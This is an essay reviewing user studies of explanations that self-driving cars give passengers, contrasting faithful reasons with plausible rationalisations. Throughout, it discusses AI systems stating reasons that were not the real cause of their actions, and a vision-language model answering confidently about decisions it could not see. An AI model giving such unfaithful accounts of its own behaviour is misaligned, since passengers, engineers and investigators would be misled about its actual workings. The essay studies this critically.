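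| Average response | Accurate text | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell even though the driving hadn't changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The loss of confidence seems sensible, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes elsewhere. The effect could be smaller in a real car, where a passenger hears one sentence once and can't compare it with two others.

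The study involved no driving policy, and participants compared the text only with the street. They would rate Policy B's "because the light is red" as accurate, and would mark down "a cyclist is crossing" even if a policy had braked because it classified the pedestrian as a cyclist. Training a text generator on such ratings would therefore reward rationalisation.

### Calm passengers and hidden errors

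The main argument against rationalisations is that they can raise trust in a policy that doesn't deserve it. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. In its experiment, 39 people each took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague enough to hide any perception errors, so a cyclist was called a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". On the other two, the explanations were specific enough to reveal errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. The errors never affected the driving.

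| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference between these and specific explanations with few errors was only 0.04 points and wasn't significant. The clearest result is that anxiety rose when the explanations exposed many errors. Vague explanations kept people about as calm as specific ones with few errors, and would have been worded the same however many objects the car had misclassified.

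This shows that the wording of an explanation can keep passengers from learning about a weakness. The car drove well on all three rides, so the rides don't show that the passengers' calm was misplaced. To test that, researchers would need to use a policy that sometimes drives badly and check whether reassuring text makes passengers slower to notice.

### Explanations that people prefer

The best argument for rationalisations is that they resemble the explanations people give for each other's driving, so nobody needs training to understand them. In Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues' *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained what a blue car was doing. Half of them thought it drove itself. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations.

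Raters preferred explanations that gave the car's purpose, such as keeping pedestrians safe, over counterfactual explanations, which described what would have made the car act differently. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the higher they rated its quality and trustworthiness. People were also as willing to attribute mental states to a self-driving car as to a human driver.

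*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* describes CEMA, a system whose explanations people rated at least as highly as human-written ones in the 2023 study. People who preferred CEMA's explanations also tended to trust self-driving cars more, but this is only a correlation, and they may have trusted such cars already.

These ratings support the claim that rationalisations are easy to understand. They can't show that the explanations describe a policy correctly, because Gyevnar and colleagues designed the animated cars' movements themselves. A policy trained to copy human driving may slow down for pedestrians without representing anything like the purpose of keeping them safe. Gyevnar and colleagues measured trustworthiness by asking raters whether they felt an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, but nobody checked whether it did.

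### When passengers want a reason

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people to watch 38 dashcam clips as if they were passengers, and to rate from 1 to 10 how much each clip needed an explanation. The clips' average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. People agreed most about a clip with sudden braking and least about one in which the car gradually sped up. Near-crashes got higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18, so they accounted for about 3% of the variation.

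Shen and colleagues also concluded that explanations increase trust, but their evidence is much weaker. They asked people where they would sit in a self-driving car with and without explanations, and treated a change of seat as a sign of relief or anxiety. Of those who would move once the car gave explanations, 83.3% were counted as relieved. The group had 18 people, so this could mean five out of six. The clips they had watched contained no explanations.

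*What and When to Explain?*, by Kim, Yeo and colleagues, also studied what passengers want to know and when, on real roads. Its passengers preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous stream, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024). Risky situations are rare in training data, so a generator that has learned the usual reasons for braking may be least reliable when passengers most want an explanation.

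Passengers also want to hear the reason before the car acts. All 20 people whom Atakishiyev and colleagues surveyed preferred this. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations build trust only if they come before the action.

A reason given before the car acts lets the passenger check the action against it, though the reason may not be faithful. If the display shows "stopping for the red light" and the car doesn't slow down, the passenger can notice the mismatch before the car reaches the junction.

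### Anticipating the car's behaviour

A rationalisation can help people predict a car's behaviour as long as the policy reacts much as a person would. Suppose a car running policy B approaches 100 red lights, and at 80 of them the vehicle ahead is already braking. A passenger who has learned from the policy's explanations that the car stops for red lights will predict a stop every time and be right at those 80. At the other 20, where no vehicle ahead is already braking, the car drives through.

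Those failures matter most to someone who shares control of the car. Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worse because they thought the system was in charge and became passive. A supervising driver who believes that policy B responds to red lights could relax at a junction where they need to intervene. A passenger with no controls has less chance to intervene but may still rely on the explanations when deciding whether to ride in the car again.

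The explanations people like best may not be the ones that help them predict what a system will do. Gyevnar and colleagues' raters least liked counterfactual statements that an intervention can check, such as "If the car in front hadn't braked, this car would have kept going". But Gyevnar and colleagues also review earlier research on simpler systems, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions. In one of those studies, by Celar and Byrne, the system judged whether a person was over the drink-driving limit, and people also found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying. A driving policy is much more complicated, so the benefit may not carry over.

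The experiments with people can't settle whether faithful reasons improve predictions about a driving policy, because of where their explanations came from:

| Study | Participants | What they experienced | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 | Simulator with automatic braking | Fixed messages from the experimenters |
| Shen and colleagues | 18 | Dashcam clips | Sentences by the experimenters |
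| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | Videos of simulated drives | Sentences by the experimenters, some with deliberate errors |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 | Virtual-reality rides | Explanation software, then edits by the experimenters |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | 20 | Dashcam scenes | A general vision-language model |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | 54 writers, 382 raters | Animations | Other participants |

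Omeiza and colleagues' software came closest to an introspective explainer. It used a model to predict the car's action from the surrounding traffic, then picked out the objects that mattered most to that prediction. When the prediction didn't match what the car did, the software instead used fixed rules to produce a rationalisation from the simulator's record of the scene.

A better experiment would use policies A and B after testers had edited images to establish what makes each one stop. On the same recorded drives, some passengers would hear the faithful reason for each stop and others would hear the spectator's reason. All of them would then predict what the car would do at a red light with an empty road ahead. Faithful reasons should help passengers with policy B predict clearly better, while passengers with policy A would hear the same reason in both groups.

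### Communicating with the car

Passengers may want to change how the car drives as well as understand it. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained simulated driving agents to follow three passenger requests: "fast", "comfort" and "stop". The framework's language models interpret each request, decide when an explanation is needed and write short justifications that emphasise safety.

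A car that takes requests from passengers could obey them without explaining itself faithfully, but a passenger may use the explanation to choose the next request. Suppose the car is going slowly because the passenger selected "comfort" ten minutes ago, but the explanation given is the wet road. The passenger will wait for the road to dry, even though selecting "fast" would make the car speed up. To help the passenger choose, the explanation has to name something the passenger could change to make the car drive differently.

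Questions from passengers create another difficulty. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed LLaVA, a general vision-language model, five scenes from real drives and asked it why the car was acting as it was. Participants accepted its answers in 78 of 100 judgements, although LLaVA had no access to the driver's decision. When the researchers asked about actions the car wasn't taking, such as a right turn when it was going straight, LLaVA answered incorrectly, and participants rejected its answers in 97 of 100 judgements.

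Seventeen of the 20 participants said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations are essential, but their participants could judge only whether an answer fitted the scene. They would find it much harder to notice a false assumption about why the car acted. If a passenger asked policy B "Why are you stopping for the light?", an answer about the red light would look correct to everyone in the car, even if the light was not the cause.

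### Finding faults and investigating accidents

An engineer who acts on a wrong stated reason can repair the wrong part of the system. Suppose policy B, which relies on brake lights, drives through a red light on an empty road. Its explanations for earlier stops all cited red lights, so the engineer assumes that it normally responds to them and missed this one, perhaps because of low sun. Training it on more images of traffic lights in low sun might improve detection, but the policy would still rely on brake lights. A faithful explanation of the earlier stops would have revealed this fault before the car ran a red light.

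Engineers can still start from a plausible reason if they treat it as a hypothesis to test, but a convincing reason may make the test seem unnecessary.

Omeiza and colleagues note that explanations that expose perception errors could help developers and could help remote operators decide when to take over. Since the same details made passengers anxious, a car might give them a shorter version. For policy B, "slowing for traffic ahead" leaves out detail but can still be faithful, while "slowing for the red light" gives the wrong cause.

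Investigators have a similar need but may have less access to the system. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest recording each action with its explanation for forensic use. Such a record would prove what text the system produced and when, but not why the car acted as it did.

To find out why the car acted as it did, investigators would have to rerun the model on the same moment with changes to the scene or the text. They would need the camera frames, the motion record, the exact version of the model and any random seed it used. An explanation that the model writes after the crash can't replace these records.

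The original text is worth keeping even if it was a rationalisation, because it shows what the passenger or supervising driver had been told. That helps in judging whether the person's reaction was reasonable.

### Displays and legal duties

Kaufman and colleagues cite Tesla and Waymo as companies that have deployed vehicles with explanation interfaces. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe one of Waymo's, a display on the outside of the car that shows pedestrians in front that the car is yielding and drivers behind that someone is crossing. The drivers can infer that the car has stopped for the pedestrian, but the display gives only a simple signal, without a generated reason for the stop.

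Omeiza and colleagues argue that automated vehicles should explain their decisions to meet transparency rules, and cite Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. That article covers how organisations tell people about the use of their personal data, so it seems a weak basis for a duty to explain why a car braked.

A duty to record data would also serve a different purpose from a duty to give reasons. A written reason gives a passenger an explanation they can understand, and recorded frames and speeds let an investigator test it. If a law required only an understandable reason, a manufacturer could comply with a rationalisation. A law meant to reveal the cause of an accident would have to require evidence that the stated reason affected the driving, or at least the records needed to check whether it did.
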